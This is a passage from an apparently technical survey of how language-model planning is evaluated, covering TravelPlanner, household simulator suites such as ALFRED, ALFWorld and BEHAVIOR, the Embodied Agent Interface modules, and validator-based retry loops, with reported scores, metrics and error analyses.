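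Gathering information can be a large part of the difficulty. In TravelPlanner, about a third of GPT-4-Turbo's plans used only flights, hotels and other details from the database when it searched for itself, compared with about three-quarters when the information was supplied. For seven-day trips, it recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notes, while the reference plans needed four. One result can determine what to look up next, so searching takes a series of decisions. But a search doesn't change the flights or hotels, so a bad choice wastes effort without ruling out a good plan.

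A single score can't show whether a model failed at reading, searching or planning, so Katz and colleagues recommend reporting results for each stage. TravelPlanner's two settings partly separate the stages, and Zhang and colleagues separate them by classifying errors. In 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, they counted 101 failures to make the whole plan fit together, such as overlapping times, and 86 cases in which Claude had the relevant information but broke a limit the user hadn't mentioned, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left.

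## Household task suites in simulated environments

Several benchmarks set chores such as "Put a hot potato on the countertop" in simulated homes. A language model directs the agent, and a program tracks the position and condition of every object. The potato task has a short solution, but an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen can't plan every step in advance because it doesn't know where the potato is.

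In a simulated home, the model often has to search for objects, which uses up actions, whereas a Blocksworld prompt states every fact. Because the initial state is partly unknown, the model usually needs a policy that chooses actions based on what it observes, instead of a fixed plan. It must also use commands that the simulator accepts, so "warm up the potato" fails if the command is "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". Some suites provide camera images instead of a list of facts.

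Many of these suites are still built on PDDL. For ALFRED, a suite with 120 simulated rooms, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) encoded the objects and rules in PDDL and had a classical planner produce 8,055 demonstrations. The planner had the location of every object, while the agent sees only what its camera shows.

### One task from instruction to success check

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of ALFRED. Fast Downward tracks the state, and fixed templates turn facts about it into sentences. The table shows the hot-potato task in an invented kitchen that follows ALFWorld's rules. The opening message lists the furniture and appliances but not what is on or inside them.

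| Command | Reply | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 1 | There is a knife and an apple | 0 of 3 |
| go to fridge 1 | The fridge is closed | 0 of 3 |
| open fridge 1 | There is a lettuce and a potato | 0 of 3 |
| take potato 1 from fridge 1 | You pick up the potato | 0 of 3 |
| go to microwave 1 | The microwave is closed | 0 of 3 |
| heat potato 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the potato | 1 of 3 |
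| go to countertop 1 | There is a knife and an apple | 1 of 3 |
| put potato 1 in/on countertop 1 | You won! | 3 of 3 |

The three conditions are that some object is hot, that a potato is on the countertop, and that a hot potato is on the countertop. The simulator checks the state directly, so any sequence of actions that reaches the goal passes, and a model can't succeed just by reporting that it has finished.

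In ALFWorld, "heat" is a single command that stands for several actions in ALFRED, such as putting the potato in the microwave and switching it on. If a command can't run, ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens", and the model has to work out why. Some mistakes are permanent. In ALFRED, for example, an agent that slices the only apple in the room can no longer put a whole, clean apple in the fridge.

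### Success, partial success and path length

Task success is 1 if the final state meets every goal condition and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the share of conditions met. ALFRED also weights both scores by path length:

weighted score = score × *L\** / max(*L\**, *L*)

*L\** is the number of actions in the demonstration, and *L* is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half credit, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus.

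In ALFRED's version of the potato task, the agent must put a hot potato slice on the counter. The task has four conditions: the potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. Suppose the demonstration takes 60 actions.

| Attempt | Actions | Task success | Conditions met | Weighted success | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
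| Does everything directly | 60 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Does everything after a long search | 120 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Puts a cold slice on the counter | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heats one slice but puts down another | 90 | 0 | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, these attempts score 50% for task success, 81% for goal conditions and 38% for path-weighted success.

Path weighting is useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, but it understates how efficient they are. The planner behind the demonstrations never had to search, so even an agent that searches sensibly loses points. Five people attempted a total of 100 ALFRED tasks in rooms new to the agents and succeeded on 91%, with a path-weighted score of 86%. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) notes that Habitat, a simulator used for navigation research, also measures path-weighted success.

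Partial credit can be misleading when scores are low. In new rooms, the best of the first models tested on ALFRED met 7.3% of goal conditions. A version that never saw the instructions met 6.6%, mostly by handling familiar objects.

### The main suites

VirtualHome, from 2018, pairs descriptions of chores with "programs" that list the steps. In their survey, Li and colleagues count 2,821 programs written by people and another 5,193 generated by the simulator. They also report that PARTNR, a suite for a person and a robot working together, has about 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated homes.

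*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two household environments with one for navigation and one for controlling a robot arm. One of the household environments, EB-ALFRED, uses an improved version of the simulator from LoTa-Bench, an earlier text-only suite. BEHAVIOR-1K covers 1,000 everyday activities, but according to *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it has detailed annotations for long tasks in only 50 categories and often requires testers to supply a lot of specialised knowledge.

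| Suite | What the model sees | Actions | Size and length | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | A described chore, sometimes with a list of facts | Named household steps | Programs of about 10–12 steps on average | Reference program or final state |
| ALFRED | Camera images, a goal and written instructions | 12 basic actions, plus "stop" | 50 actions on average in demonstrations | Final state |
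| ALFWorld | Text | Commands such as "take" and "heat" | 134 test tasks in new rooms | Final state |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Camera images | Household skills | 1,000 activities | Predefined goals |
| LoTa-Bench | Text | Household skills | 308 tasks | Final state |
| EmbodiedBench, household part | Camera images and text feedback | 70 to 298 commands | 600 tasks, up to 30 steps each | Final state |
| PARTNR | Text | Skills for two partners | About 100,000 tasks | Goal conditions, some in a set order |

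Two suites with similar chores can differ in how much searching the model has to do. EB-ALFRED has commands such as "find an apple" that locate the object for the model. In EB-Habitat, as *RoboAgent* (2026) points out, the agent can go only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so the model has to decide where to look.

A good score in text may not carry over to a simulator with images and physical limits. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on ALFWorld's text games and tested it in new rooms. The agent solved 35% of the tasks in text. In the visual simulator, it solved 26% with perfect object recognition and navigation, and 10% when it had to recognise objects from images. The text version also ignores some physical limits, such as whether a large pot fits in a microwave.

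### Which suites are nearly solved

The text-based suites are the closest to being solved. On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, *EmbodiSkill* (2026) reports success rates of 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A smaller Qwen model reached 85.8%, only five more tasks than Gemini solved by itself, using written skills that Gemini 3 Flash helped develop from training tasks. GPT-5.2 doesn't reason at length by default, so its score may understate what it can do.

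Tasks like the potato example are among the hardest for these models. Gemini solved 22 of 24 tasks that only required moving an object, compared with 15 of 23 that also required heating it. ALFWorld is therefore largely solved, and stronger models have come out since these tests.

VirtualHome also appears easy when the model gets the facts in symbolic form. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 157 household, navigation and science tasks, most of them from older suites. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from symbolic VirtualHome. OpenAI's Astra solved 80.3% of the whole set, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%.

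Suites with images have more room for improvement. On EB-ALFRED, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the original tests, with 64.0%, and *BrainMem* (2026) reports 67.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old, so current ones probably do better. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on questions about spatial relations (68.9% to 69.4%) but completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks. Poor spatial understanding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its lower planning score.

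### Longer chores, teams and smart homes

Benchmarks from 2026 add difficulties that the older suites mostly lack.

LongAct Bench, by Zhu and colleagues, has 300 episodes in houses with several rooms. Each episode combines about nine goals, such as putting a laptop on a desk, bringing a cup of coffee and turning on a lamp. The agent receives colour images, distances and object outlines. Scoring uses a checklist of where each object should end up and in what condition.

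GPT-5 met 59% of the goal conditions but completed 16% of the episodes. A human tester met 92.9% of the conditions and completed 66.7% of the episodes. If each episode had nine conditions and GPT-5 had an independent 59% chance of meeting each one, it would complete fewer than 1% of episodes. The 16% completion rate suggests that the conditions it met were concentrated in certain episodes.

GPT-5 ran inside HoloMind, a system that adds memory, a two-level planner and a critic. HoloMind raised the share of conditions met by the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from 6.1% to 51.2%, and the share of episodes it completed from zero to 15%. Scores obtained with HoloMind therefore measure the whole system, not the model alone.

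Zhu and colleagues say the tasks take people more than 500 steps and agents more than 2,000, but in their results the human tester took about 430 steps and GPT-5 took about 2,000. GPT-5 interacted with objects less often than the person, 25 times compared with 57, so its extra steps were all moving and turning.

CoCoBench, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), tests teams of two to four agents on 897 household tasks. The agents may have to divide up independent chores, keep a cabinet open until everyone has put things in it, share a single knife, or pass objects across a table. Each task is scored for both success and coordination. For independent chores, the coordination score is the duration of a reference schedule divided by the time the team took, capped at 1.

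| Model | All tasks | Dividing chores | Keeping the order | Sharing a tool | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.8% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The small Qwen model did far better than the two leading models at dividing chores, even though these tasks have the fewest dependencies between agents. Poor planning probably doesn't explain the leading models' low scores, since they did so well on the tasks with more dependencies.

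Checking only the final state can also miss mistakes along the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of the tasks, but only 47.2% of its runs followed all the rules, so at least 15.9% of its runs must have reached the goal after breaking a rule.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests how well models control devices in simulated smart homes. It has 1,100 tasks, and the largest home has 31 rooms and 135 devices. One request is to turn on all fans and air conditioners in rooms with humidity above 60%, except in the hallway. The simulator checks that the right devices changed and no others did. GPT-5 judges answers written in ordinary language, and it agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample of 200.

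Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 85.2%, when it could inspect the home and operate devices step by step. It did worst on automation rules, scoring 64.0% on tasks such as turning on certain lights whenever a sensor detects movement. When models received a summary of the home and had to answer in one go, Gemini's score fell from 95.3% in the smallest homes to 83.8% in the largest, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

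A high average score on SMH-Bench is only modest evidence of planning ability. Of its 1,100 tasks, 150 are direct commands and another 150 are just questions about the state of the home. Many others require the model to choose the right devices but not to operate them in a particular order.

### How far ordinary knowledge can take a model

Anyone who knows what a microwave is for can guess most of the plan for the hot-potato task without seeing the kitchen. ALFWorld's training program uses the same six steps for every task of this type: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object there. These steps work however the kitchen is arranged, much as the put-everything-on-the-table method in Blocksworld works however the blocks are arranged. ALFWorld has only six task types, so a few such sequences cover most of the planning. The model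 still has to search, keep track of what it has done and use the right commands.

Knowing where household objects are usually kept also shortens the search. In one sample game, the agent must find two remote controls in a living room with 31 places to look, including 21 drawers. In the printed solution, it checks the side tables, a dresser and the sofa, and finishes in ten commands without opening a drawer. Going to each drawer and opening it would take 42 commands, nearly all of the 50 that Shridhar and colleagues allowed per game in training.

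On some suites, models do about as well without images as with them. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of EB-ALFRED's tasks with images and 58.0% without them. When Chen and colleagues tested four models on CoCoBench, success averaged 40.6% with images and 42.3% without. The models still had a record of what they had done and a list of available commands, which revealed what was in the room, so they weren't relying on ordinary knowledge alone. On EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks, which have no command for finding an object, removing images cut GPT-4o's score from 57.7% to 17.4%.

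Other tests by Yang and colleagues on EB-ALFRED's basic tasks also suggest that general knowledge isn't enough. The prompt normally included ten worked examples, and GPT-4o solved 64% of the tasks. Without any examples, it solved around 40%, probably in part because the examples show how to use the simulator's commands. Removing feedback after each action lowered its success by only about 10%, so many of its plans worked without that feedback.

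In ALFWorld, an agent trained to choose commands without any feedback solved no tasks. This agent therefore could not solve the tasks by memorising command sequences, but the result is weak evidence about modern language models, which know far more about homes. Even the full agent solved only 10% of tasks in new rooms.

Suites use several methods to make guessing harder. *One Step at a Time* (2022) explains that ALFRED's leaderboard ranks models by their results in new rooms because models tend to memorise the rooms they trained in. This prevents a model from relying on its memory of a particular kitchen, but it can still use its general knowledge of kitchens. ALFRED also varies where objects start, but only among sensible places. For example, a fork can start in a drawer, but an apple can't.

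EmbodiedBench rewords some requests, for example by calling a fridge "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days". This prevents a model from simply matching the word "fridge", but requires more everyday knowledge. LongAct sometimes includes several objects of the same kind and identifies the right one by its colour or position, so the model has to look at the scene to find it. The correct devices for SMH-Bench's humidity request are even harder to guess, because they depend on the current sensor readings.

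Renaming objects and actions, as in Mystery Blocksworld, would prevent a model from using most of its ordinary knowledge about a household. A milder option is to keep the names and move the objects. Testers could run the same task with the potato in the fridge and then in a bedroom drawer, allowing enough steps to search the whole house. A model that succeeded in both cases could adapt its plan to what it found. If it succeeded only when the potato was in the fridge, it would be relying on knowledge of where potatoes are usually kept.

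## Finding the cause of a failed household task

Suppose an agent has to put a hot potato on the countertop and puts down a cold one. Its task success is zero, whatever the cause. The agent may have ignored the word "hot" in the instruction, failed to see the microwave, used a command that the simulator doesn't accept, or missed the microwave's button with its arm. It may also have planned badly and gone to the countertop before heating the potato.

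Partial credit doesn't identify the cause either. On EB-ALFRED, Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro met more of the goal conditions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but completed fewer tasks. The two models must have failed in different ways, but the scores don't show how.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits a household agent's work into four modules and tests a language model on one module at a time, while stored data or ordinary software does the rest. The tasks come from two simulators, VirtualHome (338 instructions, with 8.8 actions on average) and BEHAVIOR (100 instructions, with 14.6). The model reads a list of objects and their states, so it doesn't need vision or motor control.

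### Goals as formulas and the four modules

A description of the final state can't express every chore. Petting a cat, for example, changes nothing that a program could check afterwards. Li and colleagues therefore write goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a sequence of states and actions. Their formula for browsing the internet amounts to this:

> on the chair **then** (mouse in right hand **and** keyboard in left hand) **then** facing the computer

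A run satisfies the formula if it can be split into three consecutive stretches so that each part of the formula is true at some moment in the corresponding stretch.

Many goals can also be met in several ways. If each of two jars must hold one of two apples, either apple can go in either jar. BEHAVIOR tasks have an average of 4,164 such variants, and the checker accepts any of them.

The table shows the four modules on a task in which a robot cleans a fridge with a rag.

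| Module | What the model receives | Example of a correct output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Initial state and an instruction in English | Fridge not stained, rag next to sink | Match with a labelled goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | Initial state and formal goal | Rag next to sink, then sink on, then rag soaked, then sink off, then fridge open, then fridge not stained | Share of tasks in which the subgoals lead to the goal |
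| Action sequencing | Initial state, formal goal and available actions | Grasp rag, put it next to sink, turn on sink, soak rag, turn off sink, open fridge, clean fridge | Share of tasks in which the actions lead to the goal |
| Transition modelling | The task and the name of an action, such as "soak" | Preconditions: holding the object, next to a sink, sink on. Effect: object soaked | Match with experts' rules, and share of tasks a planner can solve with the model's rules |

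The match scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's facts that are correct) and recall (the share of the required facts that it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To test subgoals, a search program looks for short action sequences that lead from each subgoal to the next, and the simulator runs those sequences.

### Sorting the errors in a plan

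When an action can't run, a program classifies the error. The examples below use a potato in a fridge.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown name | Taking "potato 7" when there is no such object |
| Unsuitable object | Opening the countertop |
| Extra step | Opening a fridge that is already open |
| Missing step | Taking the potato from a fridge that has been closed from the start |
| Wrong order | Taking the potato from a fridge that the agent opened and then closed again |

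The program distinguishes the last two by checking whether the unmet precondition was true at any earlier point. The fridge-cleaning example appears to contain a wrong-order error. The printed rule requires the robot to be holding the rag to soak it, but in the printed plan the robot has just put the rag down. Li and colleagues show this plan running successfully, so the simulator's actual rule must differ from the printed one.

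Classifying a model's errors can correct a wrong guess about why it failed. On VirtualHome, OpenAI's o1-preview reached the goal in 65.2% of action-sequencing tasks, compared with 78.4% for Mistral Large, which isn't a reasoning model. About 18% of o1-preview's plans had unreadable formatting or unknown names, compared with 2% of Mistral Large's, while both models left out necessary steps in about 12% of plans. The gap therefore seems to come from formatting and naming errors, although Li and colleagues suggest that o1-preview overthinks short tasks and acts on irrelevant objects.

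### What the 2024 results measured

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, all of them now old. The table gives percentages for three of the strongest.

| Measure | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, VirtualHome | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 36.5 | 79.2 | 33.0 | 82.7 | 42.7 | 81.6 |
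| Subgoal decomposition | 87.6 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 39.0 | 89.4 | 60.0 |
| Action sequencing | 71.5 | 47.0 | 76.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Transition modelling, F1 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 48.0 | 69.5 |
| Transition modelling, planner success | 68.2 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 72.4 | 89.0 |
| Average | 63.3 | 59.8 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 74.9 |

In the paper's main result, o1-preview scored 74.9% on BEHAVIOR, and the next-best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.2%. Each figure is the average of the four module scores, with the two transition-modelling measures counting half each. No model had to carry out a whole chore from instruction to final action, so these figures are not the percentage of chores completed.

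Li and colleagues also report a figure of 45.2% for infeasible plans, with 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for extra steps, but they don't say what these are percentages of. The figures come from a chart of GPT-4o's errors in all four modules, so they may be shares of that model's errors. The 45.2% is not GPT-4o's average rate of infeasible plans, which was about 30% across the two planning modules and two simulators. An appendix gives the chart's figures as 41.2%, 15.5% and 16.2% instead.

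In action sequencing, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of its BEHAVIOR plans and 15% of its VirtualHome plans. Plans with extra steps must usually have counted as running, because for most models the share of plans that ran and the shares with each of the other errors already add up to about 100%.

Goal interpretation was weakest on VirtualHome, mainly because models added conditions that weren't part of the goal. GPT-4o found 59% of the required facts, but only 26% of the facts it gave were correct. For a task called "drink", it listed an open freezer as part of the final goal. Models also took everyday phrases too literally. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken directly on the table instead of on a plate.

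The two transition-modelling scores can also diverge. On VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules had an F1 score of only 34%, yet a planner found plans with them for 92% of tasks. Missing preconditions make planning easier, and the planner test doesn't check whether the plan would work in the simulator.

### Are subgoals easier than actions?

Li and colleagues conclude that breaking a chore into subgoals is no easier for a model than writing the actions directly, even though subgoals leave the individual actions to a search program. Their results support this on BEHAVIOR, where 13 of the 18 models did worse with subgoals and four did better, but not on VirtualHome, where all 18 did better with subgoals.

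One reason for the difference is that BEHAVIOR enforces more preconditions. For example, the robot must hold a cleaning tool before it can clean something, while VirtualHome doesn't check this before a similar action. The search program also allows only a limited number of actions per subgoal, so it can't always fill in steps the model left out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's BEHAVIOR plans had missing steps in 44% of cases when it wrote subgoals and 25% when it wrote actions.

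A later subgoal can also undo an earlier one. In one task, the robot had to place three sheets of plywood side by side. The model's subgoals were to put the first sheet next to the second, then the second next to the third. Moving the second sheet separated it from the first. This is a planning error in the strict sense, because each subgoal was reasonable on its own and they failed only in combination.

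### Later runs on the same interface

In 2025, 58 teams entered a contest on the same four modules, with a hidden test set of 4,745 instructions. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the winning team, AxisTilted2, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | AxisTilted2, VirtualHome | AxisTilted2, BEHAVIOR |
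|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 37.8 | 85.4 | 65.4 | 99.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition | 71.3 | 59.0 | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| Action sequencing | 67.6 | 72.0 | 82.6 | 98.0 |
| Transition modelling, F1 | 45.1 | 58.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Transition modelling, planner success | 91.0 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

AxisTilted2 reached 98% in BEHAVIOR action sequencing with a Qwen model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The team had a larger model write answers, ran them through the official checker, and had the larger model revise them using the reported errors for up to eight rounds. It then trained the small model on the corrected answers.

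The small model probably learned the simulator's rules and the format the checker requires, since a model of its size is unlikely to have become a better general planner than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bao and colleagues likewise attribute many failures of leading models to a mismatch between human language and the simulator, since people say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning the door.

The action-sequencing module is defined as receiving the full rules of the environment, but Li and colleagues' 2024 prompts described the actions only briefly, so the models had to guess some of the preconditions. A missing step could therefore mean that the model didn't know a rule rather than that it planned badly. Supplying all the rules in the prompt would separate these two causes.

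Two 2026 papers also suggest that output format and conventions matter a great deal. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) sampled five answers per VirtualHome problem, discarded malformed ones and took the most common of the rest. This raised OpenPangu-7B's success from 14% to 33% in action sequencing and from 41% to 73% in subgoal decomposition, without changing the model. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) improved goal interpretation partly by training models on the interface's output conventions.

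*ReCAPA* (2026) reports a score of 77% in BEHAVIOR action sequencing and describes this as better than o1-preview's, although o1-preview scored 81% in the original study. Both scores are well below the contest winner's 98%. The next contest, announced in Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, uses only VirtualHome, where scores can still improve.

### When the modules work together

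Testing a module with perfect inputs shows which part needs work but not how errors combine. To examine this, Li and colleagues had 15 models interpret the BEHAVIOR instructions themselves and then plan for their own version of the goal. Success in action sequencing fell for every model. GPT-4o's dropped from 47% to 42%, and its success with subgoals from 48% to 38%. Its action plans were about as likely to run as before (55%, against 53%), so the extra failures came from executable plans for the wrong goal.

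The drop is smaller than one would expect from the module scores. GPT-4o found 82% of the required goal facts, and a BEHAVIOR task has 6.7 of them on average. If it missed facts independently, it would find them all in only about 27% of tasks, and the combined success rate would be about 13%. The actual rate was 42%, so its mistakes in reading goals were probably concentrated in tasks where it would have failed anyway. Multiplying module scores therefore gives a poor estimate of the whole system's performance.

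A module can also look worse when tested alone than it does in use. In VirtualHome, a device must be plugged in before the agent can switch it on, and the correct "plug in" rule covers devices that have either a plug or a switch. GPT-4o's version covered only devices with a plug. But its rule for switching on didn't require the device to be plugged in, so a planner using only GPT-4o's rules still found a plan. When Li and colleagues combined its "plug in" rule with the correct rules for the other actions, the planner failed.

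One-attempt tests also don't measure how well a model recovers from errors. When GPT-4o received error messages and could revise its action plan up to three times, its success rate rose from 65% to 77%. In another experiment, each action on BEHAVIOR had a 10% chance of failing at random. GPT-4o reached the goal in 15% of tasks without replanning and 55% with it. The reported percentages are all multiples of five, so the experiment may have used as few as 20 tasks, but a 40-point gap is probably not due to chance. An agent that often makes mistakes but corrects them may be more useful than its single-attempt score suggests.

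### Adding perception back

The most direct way to measure the effect of perception is to keep the task the same and change what the agent receives. The ALFWorld agent described in the previous section had a success rate nine percentage points lower in the visual simulator than in text, and another 16 points lower when it had to recognise objects itself. But the agent was small and dates from 2020, so its results are weak evidence about current models. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) applies a similar design to robot experiments on a laboratory bench, giving newer models such as GPT-6 Astra the same tasks and budget through different control interfaces.

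BEHAVIOR's physical version gives a rougher comparison. It has 50 chores that take 6.6 minutes on average, and the system must interpret camera images and control two arms, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning entry in a 2025 contest. The runner-up, *Openpi Comet* (2025), reports a score of 0.345 on its validation tasks. According to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, this score gives partial credit for each part of the goal, so the system met about a third of the conditions. The tasks and systems differ from those in the text-based contest, so the gap between 0.345 and AxisTilted2's 98% can't be attributed to perception and control alone. But a household robot clearly has much left to do even when its symbolic plans are nearly perfect.

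An agent also has to recognise when it has finished, which none of the four modules tests. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) introduces VIGIL, a set of 1,000 episodes in which the agent sees images but is not told whether its actions worked. VIGIL scores the final state of the world separately from the agent's final report. In one group of tasks, most models achieved the required state more than 80% of the time, so failures in that group mainly reflect wrong reports. VIGIL also tests simple skills alone and in combination. If a model succeeds at each skill but fails when combining them, the cause must be the combination or the final judgement. The agent works from its own observations throughout, so its earlier mistakes can still affect later steps.

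## Whether the model or its tools did the planning

In the system built by La Malfa and colleagues, language models write the problem in PDDL and a classical planner searches for a plan, so the system's score measures the models and the planner together. Testers can give a model the same problem in at least five ways, each leaving the model a different share of the work.

| Setting | What the model does | What does the search | What a high score shows |
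|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | Writes the whole plan | The model, if anything does | The model can produce valid plans, by whatever means |
| One action at a time | Chooses each action after seeing the new state | The model, while a simulator tracks the state | The model can choose useful actions when it doesn't have to work out their effects |
| Generate, validate and retry | Writes plans until one passes | The model proposes and the validator rejects | The model produces a valid plan at least once in the attempts allowed |
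| Translate and call a planner | Writes the problem in PDDL | The planner | The model can describe the problem correctly, if testers check the plan against the original problem |
| Write a program | Writes code that solves any instance of the domain | The program, unless it follows a fixed recipe | The model can state a method that works for the whole domain |

For direct generation, one of the prompts used by Valmeekam and colleagues gives the domain and instance in PDDL and asks only for a sequence of actions. A reasoning model may still write out its reasoning at length first, which counts as the model's own effort because no other program contributes to it.

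### Retrying with a validator

If each of *k* independent attempts is valid with probability *q*, at least one is valid with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, as given earlier. With ten attempts and a perfect validator, a model whose plans are valid only 20% of the time therefore looks nearly reliable, with a success rate of 89%.

Retries help much less when valid plans are very rare. If each attempt has a small chance *q* of producing a valid plan, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is roughly *kq* while *kq* is small, and an even chance takes about 0.7/*q* attempts. For a 1,000-action plan and a model with 99% accuracy per action, *q* is about 0.00004 if errors are independent. Ten attempts then have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of producing a valid plan, and an even chance takes about 16,000 attempts.

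The formula is also wrong if *q* is an average over easy and hard problems. If a model solves the same 20% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, *q* is 0.2, but ten attempts still solve only 20% of the problems.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports data that look much like this. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions. It wrote a complete plan and, if the plan was invalid, started again without being told what was wrong. It solved 65 problems. The median number of attempts was two on the problems it solved and 15 on those it didn't. If *q* were the same for every problem, solving 65 of 102 within 15 attempts would imply a *q* of about 6.5%, and a typical success would take about six attempts, not two. Some problems must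 have been easy for Haiku and others nearly impossible, so more retries would probably have added little.

A validator can also report why a plan failed. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a loop in which a language model suggests plans and external critics check them. A critic may return only "try again", one error, or a list of all the errors. Any plan the critics accept is valid under their rules, but the system can find a plan only if the model eventually proposes it.

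The main evidence for LLM-Modulo on formal domains comes from the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 retried problems it had already failed once, with error messages from VAL for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of 50 Logistics problems (70%), but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, its overall Blocksworld success rate with feedback would be about 88% (the 34% it solved at first plus 82% of the rest). These results are now mainly of historical interest because recent models solve nearly all such problems in one attempt.

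They also don't show how much the error messages helped. GPT-4 ran at temperature zero, so repeating a prompt would have produced essentially the same plan, and any change to the prompt gave it a new attempt. Göbel and colleagues cite later work by Stechly and colleagues that attributes the gains from this kind of prompting to repeated sampling with a reliable verifier, not to the content of the criticism.

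The verifier has to be reliable. Suppose a model judge accepts 90% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones, and the model generates new plans until the judge accepts one. If 20% of the model's plans are valid, the accepted plan will be invalid about 31% of the time. If only 1% are valid, it will be invalid about 92% of the time. A judge can also reject correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems when it criticised its own solutions than when it made a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings.

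### Feedback during the attempt

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tried to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. They used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so an ordinary search program can solve any of them almost instantly. Four models attempted 50 random puzzles without tools.

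GPT-5-Thinking had the best first-attempt score, 30%, with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search method. Each model then got up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, starting from the last valid position it had reached. Depending on the version of the test, models received no feedback, were told the error, or were told both the error and the length of the shortest solution. With both kinds of feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's score rose to 68%.

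That rise is less impressive than it looks, because four independent attempts with a 30% chance each would produce at least one success 76% of the time, although the puzzles left after a first failure are probably harder than average. More detailed feedback raised GPT-5-Thinking's score with this prompt but lowered it with another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their highest score, 18%, without feedback.

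The testing program kept the valid part of each failed answer, so it helped reach the goal. This may have mattered more for Gemini, which solved one puzzle in 50 at first. Four fresh attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would raise that to only about 8%.

Schepanowski and Ling also tested the models one move at a time. Each prompt gave the current position, the legal moves and the previous move, and a run ended when a position repeated or after 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, while GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit.

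Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence that models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the state. But the prompt contained only the latest move, so the model had to plan afresh each time and had no record of the positions it had already visited. A model that can sometimes solve the whole puzzle in one answer may still fail here if it starts on a different route at every call. The result is strong evidence against using models in this way, but weaker evidence about how well they plan when they have a record of earlier moves.

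Göbel and colleagues gave their model more help through a program called PyPDDLEngine, which let Claude Haiku 4.5 take one action at a time, see the new state, list the possible actions, review its history and start over. They compared this approach with the whole-plan retries described above and with Fast Downward, giving all three the same three-minute limit.

| Method | Solved, of 102 | Tokens per solved problem |
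|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | – |
| Haiku, whole plans with retries | 65 | 44,705 |
| Haiku, one action at a time | 68 | 254,796 |

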